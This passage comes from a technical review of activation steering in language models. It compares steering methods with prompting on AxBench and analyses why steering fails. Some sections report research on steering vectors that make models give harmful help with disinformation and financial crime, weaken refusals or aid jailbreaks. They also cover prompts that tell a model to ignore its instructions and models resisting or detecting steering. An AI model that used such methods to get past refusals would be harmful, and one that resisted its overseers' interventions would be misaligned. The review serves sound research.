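where S records how far a concept's activations spread in each direction around a common centre, and r sets how heavily the other concepts count. They keep only the part of the steering vector that lies along the leading eigenvectors of A. Suppose the target's spread is 4 along one axis and 9 along another, and the other concepts' average spread is 1 and 9. With r = 1, A has the values 3 and 0, so the filter keeps the first axis and can drop the second, even though the target varies more along the second. With the skewed examples, the filtered vectors kept 88% of the score they had reached with balanced ones.

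Steering with a sparse autoencoder treats a concept as a dictionary entry. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a common version called clamping. They encode the activation, replace the strength z of one feature with a chosen value c, decode the result and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

h' = h + (c − z)·d

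where d is the feature's direction in the dictionary. So clamping is also addition, but it adds less when the feature is already active. It needs no examples of the concept, only a feature with the right label.

A third way to find a direction starts from a nonlinear classifier. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, train one at each layer to predict whether a text has the concept. They then compute its gradient g at every training example, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the prediction most, and average the products of these gradients with themselves:

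M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The next classifier uses M to give more weight to the directions that mattered to the previous one, and the two steps repeat several times. The leading eigenvector of the final M is that layer's concept direction, and the researchers add one such vector at every layer.

This can find directions that averages miss. Suppose strong opinions lie at 1 or −1 along some axis, depending on the side they take, and mild ones lie at 0. Strong and mild opinions both average 0, so the basic recipe returns no direction. A classifier that has learned x² has gradients of 2 and −2 at the strong opinions. Multiplying each gradient by itself gives 4 in both cases, so M identifies the axis. But adding a vector along that axis still moves the text toward only one side.

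Beaglehole and colleagues used as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept to steer models toward human languages, programming languages, Shakespearean English and particular product ratings, and toward several concepts at once. They report that earlier contrastive methods failed on some of these.

### Separating angle from length

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Rotation methods change only the direction, on the assumption that a concept is an angle. Let s be a concept direction of length 1, r the length of the activation, and v the direction, also of length 1, of the part of the activation that is perpendicular to s. Rotation to a chosen cosine γ with the concept direction gives

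h' = r·(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·v)

For example, if s is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with s. Rotating it to a cosine of 0.8 gives (4, 3), which still has length 5. Adding 2.33 along s gives (5.33, 4), which points in the same direction as (4, 3) but has length 6.67. Only the rotation changes the second coordinate, from 4 to 3.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the assumption on seven models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They used four datasets, two on sentiment and one each on truthfulness and toxicity, and trained separate probes on the raw activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the length alone. The probes on rescaled activations were about as accurate as those on raw ones, and the length-only probes stayed near chance, so the information about these concepts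 is almost entirely in the direction of the activations.

The length of the activations still affects the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva compared rotation with an addition that they adjusted at every token to reach the same cosine. At high strengths, rotation harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text and its score on a general knowledge test much more than addition did. When they rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7, also making them 20% longer cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. The scores for the target concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

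They suggest that an activation of fixed length has limited room, so a strong concept crowds out other information. By the rotation formula, if an activation starts out nearly perpendicular to s, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks everything else in it to √(1 − 0.49), or 71% of its former size. The next layer may still receive the same input as after addition, because many models, including Llama, rescale activations before each layer. But every layer adds its output to the unscaled vector, so later outputs outweigh the shrunken information more than they normally would. Lengthening the activation by 20% restores that information to 86% of its former size, and plain addition never shrinks it. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it separately.

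### Concepts as volumes

A conceptor represents a concept as a fuzzy region with different widths in different directions. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* computes it from R, the average of hhᵀ over the example activations:

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and α controls how much the conceptor lets through. Multiplying an activation by C scales its component along an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue σ by σ/(σ + α⁻²). With α = 10, the component keeps 90% of its size if σ is 0.09, half if σ is 0.01, and about 9% if σ is 0.001. Steering replaces h with either βCh or the mixture (1 − β)h + βCh, where β is the strength.

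Conceptors can be combined with logical operations such as NOT and AND. Negating a conceptor C gives I − C, which suppresses the concept, while AND keeps only what two concepts share. In a multiple-choice test on Gemma-2-2B, combining a conceptor for views on abortion with the negation of one for LGBTQ rights raised the probability of options about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the probability of options about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22.

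A conceptor only rescales the components an activation already has, so if an activation has no component along some eigenvector of the conceptor C, multiplying by C cannot create one, whereas addition can. The paper nevertheless argues that conceptors can achieve anything addition can, because the region contains nearly all of the usual steering vector.

The direct comparison also gives only limited support for conceptors. On 500 new prompts, conceptors raised the sentiment score of Gemma-2-2B's text 68% of the time, against 56% for both additive baselines, but the advantage was only three or four points for political leaning and depression. Steering by mixture produced degenerate text in 13% of configurations, compared with 30% for a difference of averages, but steering by replacement did so in 38%. The difference of averages was taken between texts about the concept and random sentences.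 Because it pooled positive and negative sentiment, the study did not test conceptors against the usual vector from negative to positive.

### Interventions learned from their effect on text

Learned interventions use the model's output to compute a change, whereas the methods above use it only afterwards, to choose the change's strength. RePS, the method in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), learns from pairs of answers to the same instruction, one ordinary and one that works in the concept. It trains a steering vector so that adding the vector makes the answer with the concept more probable than the ordinary one, and removing an activation's component along the vector makes the ordinary answer more probable.

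A learned intervention can also depend on the context. *MetaSteer*, by Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), changes four weight matrices in the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens. Each matrix W becomes

W' = W + λABᵀ

where A and B are narrow trained matrices and λ sets the strength. The layer multiplies W' by the current activation, so the same trained numbers cause different changes at different tokens. Jafari and colleagues compared the average change for each of 150 concepts with the direction from contrastive addition. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and less well for changes in how a text develops an argument.

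MetaSteer uses the same trained matrices for every concept, including new ones, so the model's input has to include both the concept and the instruction. Because MetaSteer also changes weights, it is close to finetuning a model to follow one kind of prompt.

### The AxBench ranking

By early 2025, researchers had tested most steering methods only on small, separate tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common task. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from machine-written labels of sparse autoencoder features. Each concept has 144 short training examples, half with the concept and half without.

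Each method then had to bring the concept into answers to ten unrelated instructions. A language model gave every answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three. Steering methods used five of the instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and were scored on the other five. The prompting baseline used an instruction that another language model had written for the concept.

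| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full finetuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of finetuning that adds a small trained matrix to existing weights, and ReFT-r1 is a vector trained for both detection and steering. Prompting scored highest, followed by finetuning, and most steering methods scored far lower. Prompting's lead was also wider on the larger model, since its score rose from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to about 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the score for the difference of averages hardly changed.

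Probe directions were among the best methods at detecting concepts, as the detection column shows, but among the worst at steering toward them. This is consistent with the proof that the best vector for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing it.

Finetuning and steering overlap more than the ranking suggests. AxBench counts LoReFT as finetuning, but LoReFT leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies a trained edit to the activations of the prompt. Its high score shows that editing activations can work well when the edit is more flexible than a single vector and is trained to produce the desired output.

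### Strength against fluency

The harmonic mean of a concept score c, an instruction score i and a fluency score f is

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any of them is zero. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle while a researcher steers the model toward baseball. The scores might change with steering strength like this:

| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
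|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

At strength 2, the answer explains descaling and mentions baseball once. At 4, it is mostly about baseball and reads awkwardly, and at 8 it no longer mentions the kettle. The benchmark uses the harmonic mean because the ordinary mean would give the unsteered answer 1.33 even though it never mentions baseball.

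The researcher also has to use the same strength for every instruction. Suppose a second question, about tax returns, scores 0 at strength 2, because the answer doesn't mention baseball yet, and 1.50 at strength 4. The two questions average 0.75 at strength 2 and 1.35 at strength 4, so the researcher would choose 4, although it makes the kettle answer worse. A low average on AxBench can therefore include some good answers among many that score zero.

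In the real benchmark, increasing the strength lowered the instruction score for every steering method. The concept score also fell after a peak in the earlier layers, but in the later layers it mostly kept rising while the answers got worse in other ways.

### How far the gap has closed

Sparse autoencoders scored poorly partly because of how their features were chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by how strongly they affect the model's output, which nearly tripled the autoencoders' AxBench score. With this change, the autoencoders outperformed the other methods that work on activations at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

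Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features by matching them with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. Several of the resulting feature sets came close to AxBench's LoRA score, though prompting still did better. They kept only concepts that had a well-matched feature, and prompting also scored higher on these than on AxBench's original concepts. Their result shows that a dictionary can steer well toward concepts it contains, but it is weaker evidence about whether a dictionary contains the concept someone wants.

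Better training helped more. Steering vectors trained with RePS beat prompting at one layer of Gemma-2-2B (0.756 against 0.698) but not at the other. On the larger models they scored lower than prompting, with 1.269 against 1.547 on Gemma-3-27B. Combining RePS with LoRA, which is more flexible than a single vector, beat prompting at both layers of the 2B model but did worse than the single vector on the larger models.

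The original benchmark and three later studies all tested Gemma-2-9B, though with different judges, prompts and settings:

| Method | Steering | Prompting in the same study |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 (January 2025) | 0.630 | 1.075 |
| RePS vector (May 2025) | 0.892 | 1.075 |
| MetaSteer (September 2026) | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| Filtered difference of averages (October 2026) | 0.84 | 1.03 |

Prompting's score ranges from 1.03 to 1.24 across the table, so only comparisons within a row are safe. MetaSteer is the only method in the table that beats prompting, and it did so on all six models that Jafari and colleagues tested. The test concepts were new, but they came from the same family of AxBench concepts as the training data, and the model still receives the concept as part of its input. The result shows that training can make a model better at incorporating a named concept, but not that a vector can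 replace the name.

The filtered vectors of Xenos and colleagues are a cleaner test of steering because they require no training and only one is added, at a single layer. They scored 75% to 151% higher on AxBench than the basic recipe but remained behind prompting on all three models. On truthfulness, personality and emotion, they beat prompting on all three. The margin varied widely. For example, steering scored 86.3 out of 100 for personality in Qwen3-8B, against 85.8 for prompting, and 80.3 for truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, against 58.7.

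However, the comparison gave steering an advantage. Xenos and colleagues tuned the filter and the strength separately for each concept, but used short instructions as prompts, without a comparable search for better wording. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting lowered the truthfulness score from 79.5 to 71.9. That score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a prompt that makes a model cautious could lower it without making the model say anything false.

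They also had 23 people rate 296 answers from AxBench. These ratings ranked the four steering methods and the unsteered model in the same order as the automated judge's scores, with the filtered vectors clearly first. The raters saw no prompted answers, so their ratings support the ranking among steering methods but not the comparison with prompting.

Results also depend on how specific the concept is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Steering sometimes matched or beat prompting at the coarsest level but fell well behind at the two finer ones, while prompting worked about equally well at all three. This may explain why steering does better on "extraverted" or "angry" than on AxBench, where many concepts are narrow topics.

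### When words stop working

Later text in a conversation can weaken or override a prompt. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward five AxBench concepts over 20 turns and counted the replies that were fluent and included the concept. The share fell from 93% to 80% with filtered vectors, and from 91% to 71% with an instruction at the start of the conversation. With the basic steering recipe, it fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck in repetitive loops. Steering held up better than prompting, but only with a vector that already worked well at the beginning.

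Steering suppressed behaviour better than written instructions did when a user tried to override those instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained vectors for 20 rules about what an answer may contain and applied them in reverse to suppress the behaviour each rule describes. They also gave the model written instructions to avoid the behaviour, then had the user tell the model to ignore them. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, steering scored 0.734 out of 2, while the written instruction scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after. In a separate test without attempts to override them, written instructions did better than steering, scoring 1.258 against 1.031.

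The attack worked better on larger models, which Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute to larger models being better at following instructions, including instructions to disregard earlier ones. Steering is less vulnerable to it because a user cannot remove the vector by writing a prompt. Finetuning would also avoid specifying the intended behaviour in the visible text, but undoing it would require changing the weights again or removing the added matrix.

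As of late 2026, prompting still works better than steering for making a model write about a specific topic. Steering works better for some broad traits and for behaviour that has to persist through hostile or very long conversations. These comparisons all use open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and prompting has tended to improve as models grow.

### Reaching a concept and using it

A prompt can influence the answer only through the activations that the model computes from it. Copying the activations of a prompted answer into an unprompted run, at every token, would reproduce the same probabilities. So even though prompting leads on AxBench, there is always a change to the activations that has the same effect as the prompt. The benchmark measures how well simple methods approximate that change. A fixed vector approximates it only crudely, because a prompt's effect can differ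 at every token.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) imitates a prompt's effect with a steering strength that varies from token to token. This method compares well with prompting on AxBench and on persona traits, but prompting is still better for complex formatting instructions.

Steering may succeed through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text. For example, a vector in a late layer might raise the logits of "pitcher", "innings" and "home run". The answer would then mention baseball, and the judge would give it a high concept score, even if the model normally produces those words through a representation of the sport in much earlier layers. AxBench scores only the text, so it cannot distinguish between the two mechanisms.

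In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, some features responded to a recognisable pattern in the input and others had a recognisable effect on the output, but only a few in the two Gemma models did both strongly. A feature that makes the model write about baseball is therefore often a poor indicator of whether it is reading about baseball. To show that the model uses a direction, a researcher would need to check, besides steering with it, that the direction is active in ordinary text about the concept and that removing it makes the model handle the concept worse.

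Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train these models to follow written instructions, but not to respond sensibly to an added vector. Part of prompting's advantage may therefore come from post-training, and a comparison on base models could turn out differently.

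## Why steering fails on some inputs and damages other behaviour

Benchmarks like AxBench report averages, and an average can rise while steering makes many individual answers worse. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at the individual inputs. They took 40 datasets of two-option questions, each about one behaviour, and applied the basic steering recipe to Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question they computed

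m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. If the line slopes upward, steering works on that question. If it slopes downward, pushing toward the behaviour makes the model less likely to show it. In several datasets, the line sloped downward for almost half of the questions.

A useless vector that only made the model prefer A would also help on about half of the questions and hurt on the rest, because the answer that showed the behaviour was A in half of them and B in the other half. Tan and colleagues found such biases in many datasets, although they had balanced the training examples to cancel them. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the matching answer was A and others when it was B, and "Yes" was generally easier than "No". These biases explained much of the variation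 between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

The same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models, which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour or its dataset than on the model. Vectors also transferred better to new prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a practical problem because people mostly use steering to get behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

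### What predicts a steerable behaviour

Braun looked for the cause of steering failures in the training activations, using 36 datasets from the same collection. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

An average of activation differences makes a poor steering vector if the differences point in different directions. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) average to (1, 1), which is shorter than either and 45 degrees away from both, while (2, 0) and (−2, 0) average to zero. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector equals the vector's length divided by theirs. That average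 is about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets, so even there a typical difference points about 60 degrees away from the vector, and it is less than 0.25 for the least steerable ones.

Higher agreement among the differences went with larger effects and fewer reversals. So did better separation of the two groups of activations along the steering direction, which Braun measured as

d' = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

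If the groups average 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.25 in each gives a d' of 8 and almost no overlap. A standard deviation of 2 gives a d' of 1, and many activations from the "without" group already lie beyond the average of the "with" group.

Other linear classifiers could separate the groups even in the least steerable datasets. This is weak evidence that a better direction was available, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. With so few activations, a linear probe can fit even arbitrary labels.

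Braun also tried seven ways of collecting the activations, using different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities with each other from 0.07 to 0.86. No version clearly outperformed the others, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one version were usually hard to steer with all of them. Steering moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the version.

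Instructions and worked examples made the training differences agree much more closely but didn't make steering more reliable, so high agreement isn't enough. An instruction may shift every activation in a similar way, which would raise the agreement without improving the estimate of the behaviour. However, all the tests used the format with a filled-in answer, which may have put the other versions at a disadvantage. Braun presents both predictors as correlations and suspects that a coherent linear representation of the behaviour causes both.

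The questions that were easy to steer varied much more across the seven vectors. For some pairs of vectors, success on individual questions was negatively correlated. Steering that fails on a question with one vector may therefore succeed with another, so the question isn't inherently unsteerable. But two vectors would produce the same pattern if one biased the model toward answering A and the other toward answering B.

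### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, offers an account of why steering is unpredictable even if concepts are linear. Each input has its own difference vector, which is the model's activation for a prompt that asks for the target concept minus its activation for the same prompt without that request. The line along this vector is the *central axis*, and moving along it leads to a state in which the model expresses the concept fluently.

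Under the hypothesis, the difference vector is a sum of contributions from many concepts, each with a fixed direction. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel because the total lies on the axis. A steering vector is averaged over other inputs, so it usually also pushes perpendicular to this input's axis. The *normal plane* is a two-dimensional slice through the perpendicular directions. It contains the target concept's perpendicular part and the main variation in the other concepts' perpendicular parts.

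When the sideways push favours the target over the other concepts combined, it falls in a *sensitive sector* of this plane, and the target appears at a low steering strength. Otherwise the target appears only at a higher strength or not at all. The sectors are the same at every point along the axis, so together they form a cylinder.

Removing a steering vector's component along the difference vector shows how far it pushes sideways, but the difference vector alone doesn't determine whether that push helps or hinders the target concept. Suppose a plane contains three concept directions, P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (1, 1), and P is the target. A difference vector of (2, 2) could be either 2P + 2Q or 3R − P − Q. In the first case P contributes (2, 0), with a sideways part of (1, −1). In the second it contributes (−1, 0), with a sideways part of (−0.5, 0.5). A steering vector that leans toward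 (1, −1) therefore helps in the first case and hinders in the second. Such ambiguities always exist when there are more concept directions than dimensions.

Gao and colleagues tested this hypothesis on 100 AxBench concepts with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2-7B-Chat, at two layers of each. In one experiment, they gradually removed the sideways part of the steering vector. The target concept then appeared only at higher strengths, and the text stayed coherent up to higher strengths. This fits the hypothesis, but removing the sideways part also shortens the vector. If the vector is 60 degrees from the axis, removing the entire sideways part halves the vector's length, so we would expect to need a higher strength anyway.

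Another experiment compared pairs of inputs for the same concept. If the difference vector determined the sector, inputs with similar difference vectors should respond at similar strengths. The correlation between the two similarities was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. Unpredictable sectors could explain this result, but so could influences the difference vector doesn't capture, or noise in measuring when the concept first appears.

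The most direct evidence comes from mapping the space around individual inputs. Gao and colleagues optimized vectors of different lengths to produce a target sentence, used the main direction among them as an axis, and measured the model's loss at points around it. In their detailed example, steering into some sectors around the axis lowered the loss, while steering into the opposite sectors raised it, and the sectors stayed in nearly the same place along the axis. The sectors' shapes varied from one input to the next.

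The theory assumes that concepts have fixed directions and that their contributions add up, which rules out curved representations. It also assumes that each point in the space determines an output, whereas the experiments intervened in middle layers. Its rule that the target appears when it outweighs the other concepts is also an assumption, not a consequence of the geometry.

The claim that sectors are unpredictable also assumes that concept strengths can take any value. In the example above, the second reading has the target decreasing in a text that expresses it. The algebra allows this, but it is strange. If only a few concepts are active at once, as sparse autoencoders assume, many of the alternative readings are ruled out. The theorem also covers only predictions made from the difference vector and the steering vector. A steered output depends on all of the model's activations, so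 a predictor that uses more of them might still identify which inputs will fail.

### When one direction is enough

Many reported failures may come from using the wrong layer or strength. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, which concerns steering with a single direction, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that most comparisons fix one or a few layers for all concepts, although the best layer varies by concept. They studied 20 concepts, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion weights. For each concept, an optimizer tried 50 combinations of layer and strength and scored the text for the presence of the concept and for coherence.

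To shorten the search, they measured how well the training differences agreed at each layer and tried only the 15 layers with the highest agreement. The number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score fell from an average of 13.7 to 8.2, and the best score barely changed. So agreement helps find a layer, even though Braun got no benefit from raising it with better prompts. The shortcut noticeably lowered the score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case.

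Some concepts remained hard after a good search. To find out why, Robertson and colleagues collected differences from five pairs of prompts on each of 100 questions and computed a concept's *granularity*:

G = (average cosine within a question) / (average cosine over all pairs)

If the five prompt pairs give different directions for the same question, the prompts are inconsistent, and filtering or grouping them can help. If they give similar directions for each question but the direction changes from question to question, G is high and averaging can't fix the problem. In an extreme case, where 100 questions have perpendicular directions of equal length, the average has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each.

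Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46) and need longer searches (0.44). Granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in best scores, so other differences between concepts must matter too. The study supports the view that a useful single direction often exists. However, each score pools many questions, so a high score doesn't rule out the reversals Tan and colleagues found on individual inputs.

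### What else changes

Even when steering reaches its target, it can make the rest of the answer worse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Besides the target concept, it measured properties such as fluency, relevance to the question, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks.

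No activation method beat prompting in the trade-off between expressing the target concept and limiting the average of eleven kinds of damage. Some methods expressed the concept more strongly, but they all caused more damage. On the 9B model, the all-layer version of the token-by-token method from *Steer Like the LLM* raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2 and caused an average loss of 0.12, with each measure weighted equally. A different weighting could change how the methods compare, because their ranking differs from one measure to another.

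The table shows changes relative to unsteered text from Gemma-2-2B in a test across languages, with every score out of 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained (English) | Relevance lost (English) | Fluency lost (English) | Relevance lost (other languages) | Fluency lost (other languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
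| Token-by-token steering, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

In English, the RePS vector and prompting introduced the concept about equally well, but the vector reduced relevance more than four times as much. In the other languages, the concept gains of all four methods stayed nearly the same, but the RePS vector and the difference of averages damaged fluency much more. If only the concept were measured, these vectors would appear to transfer well to other languages.

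An answer that has to mention an unrelated topic inevitably loses some relevance. This happens with prompting too, and a cruder prompt that used one fixed sentence for every concept lowered relevance by 0.30. The comparison between steering and prompting therefore depends partly on how well the prompt is written.

Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. Steering in the opposite direction removed the improvement or made the scores worse. If steering only disrupted the model, steering in either direction should have done similar harm. So at least some off-target effects seem to come from overlap between the steering direction and other concepts.

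### How much of the effect is specific

Steering in a random direction also changes a model's answers, so researchers need to measure how much of a steering effect any direction would have caused. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They scaled each vector until it caused the same Kullback–Leibler divergence, about 0.1, in the output probabilities on unrelated prompts, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

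At this matched level of disturbance, 320 random directions produced on average 26.5% of the steering vector's effect. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the vector, which are more than 70 degrees away from it, produced 73%. The vector therefore passed the usual test of beating random directions, but many other vectors would pass too. Direction did matter, since reversing the vector changed the score from +4.2 to −3.9. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

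To find out how the vector changed the models' behaviour, Luo and colleagues then wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user states the fact correctly and one in which the user gets it wrong. They scored Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in two ways each. In all four cases, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, and in three it also lowered that score when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the models disagree with the user, which looks like honesty in a test where every user is mistaken.

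Results were better when three human raters judged freely written answers. Steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were mistaken, without making it less accurate with users who were right. Qwen hardly changed. The verdict on the same vectors therefore depended on how their effects were measured, and the automatic judge failed its calibration against the human ratings.

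### Harmful answers from a narrow vector

Finetuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can do the same. They finetuned a model on insecure code, ran the original and finetuned models on the same programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added this average to the original model's activations at a few middle layers while it processed the prompt and generated its first few tokens.

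The steered models gave harmful help with requests far from programming, such as disinformation and financial crime. Cao and colleagues counted answers that were both harmful and reasonably coherent. These are the percentages on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests:

| Model | Original | Finetuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
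| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Steering did more harm than the finetuning that the vector came from. One likely reason is that the vector was applied at a strength of 3, which triples the average shift that finetuning caused at the chosen layers. The steered answers also contained less irrelevant code, which made them more usable.

Strong steering can look deceptively safe when measured by the rate of coherent harmful answers. In a separate sweep of steering strengths on Qwen3.5-27B, this rate rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. The rate fell because the model could no longer write coherently, and nothing suggests that it had become willing to refuse again.

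"Misalignment" is a broad term for these results, because the benchmarks consist of direct requests for harmful help and so mainly measure whether a model still refuses. The original work on finetuning also found harmful views in answers to harmless open-ended questions, and distinguished this from an ordinary loss of refusals. Vectors from models finetuned on *secure* code caused no comparable increase, so the effect depends on what the vector contains. But vectors that don't come from harmful data can also weaken refusals. Cao and colleagues cite work in which random vectors did so, and other work in which steering toward a structured output format such as JSON made jailbreaks more successful.

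### Models that return to the question

Large models sometimes recover from steering while it is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered them with sparse autoencoder features unrelated to the requests. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability but began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly sensible explanation.

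The researchers set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart. The count includes only explicit recoveries, so it misses answers that return to the topic without an explicit restart.

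A model that restarts its answer may be responding to the strange text it has already written rather than to anything unusual in its activations. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the *unsteered* model the beginning of an off-topic answer. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in the same test, so the text alone can trigger a correction.

That explanation fits less well with what the model writes after correcting itself. The researchers had the steered model continue either from its own natural correction or from on-topic text of the same length. The continuation improved about twice as much after a natural correction, so something besides the recent on-topic words helped the model stay on topic. Disabling 26 features associated with being on or off topic reduced restarts by a quarter, while disabling random features did not reduce them.

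An instruction to stop and return to the topic raised the share of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Finetuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but did not raise its success rate. Resistance to steering can protect a model from someone tampering with its activations, but it can also interfere with steering meant to make the model safer.

To show that a model detects the injection itself, one has to count how often it names the injected concept and how often it reports one when nothing was injected. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses both counts for models finetuned on 500 injected concepts and tested on 121 new ones. It tests separately whether these models are harder to steer toward wrong answers, since a model could detect an injection and still be steered by it. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work by Lindsey in which models sometimes detected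 changes to their activations.

### Three explanations of failure

Suppose steering toward honesty works on questions about history but fails on questions about feelings. The vector may be a bad estimate of a direction that would work on both. The right direction may change gradually with the topic, because the geometry is curved. Or the model may have no single representation of honesty, only separate ones for factual accuracy and sincerity.

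If steering fails because the vector was badly estimated, a better estimate should fix it. The cleanest test is to train one vector directly on the outputs for many inputs and then apply it to new inputs. If steering works on nearly all of them, a single direction existed and the earlier estimate missed it. Vectors trained on outputs score several times higher on AxBench than differences of averages, so bad estimates probably account for many of the low average scores. But more data of the same kind would rarely help. In most of Braun's datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. The error is more likely to lie in the choice of examples, layer or strength.

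If a concept's geometry is curved, even the best steering vector shared across all inputs should fail on some of them, and the direction that works should vary systematically with the activation. To test this, a researcher could estimate a separate vector for each new input from the training examples nearest to it. These local vectors should steer better than the shared one, and neighbouring inputs should have similar vectors. Representations of days and ages behave somewhat like this, but nobody knows whether representations of honesty do.

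If the model has several representations of the concept, the training differences should fall into distinct groups. A vector from one group should work within that group and fail in the others, and removing its direction should impair behaviour only in the matching contexts. The model is less likely to lack the concept completely where a written instruction succeeds.

The usual diagnostics can't distinguish steering directions that vary along a curve from directions that fall into separate groups. Suppose half of the questions give one direction and the other half give a direction at right angles to it. The average cosine between questions is then 0.5. It is also 0.5 when the directions are spread evenly over a fan of about 160 degrees. If prompts agree perfectly on each question, granularity is about 2 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, we have to check the full set of directions for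 a gap in the middle.

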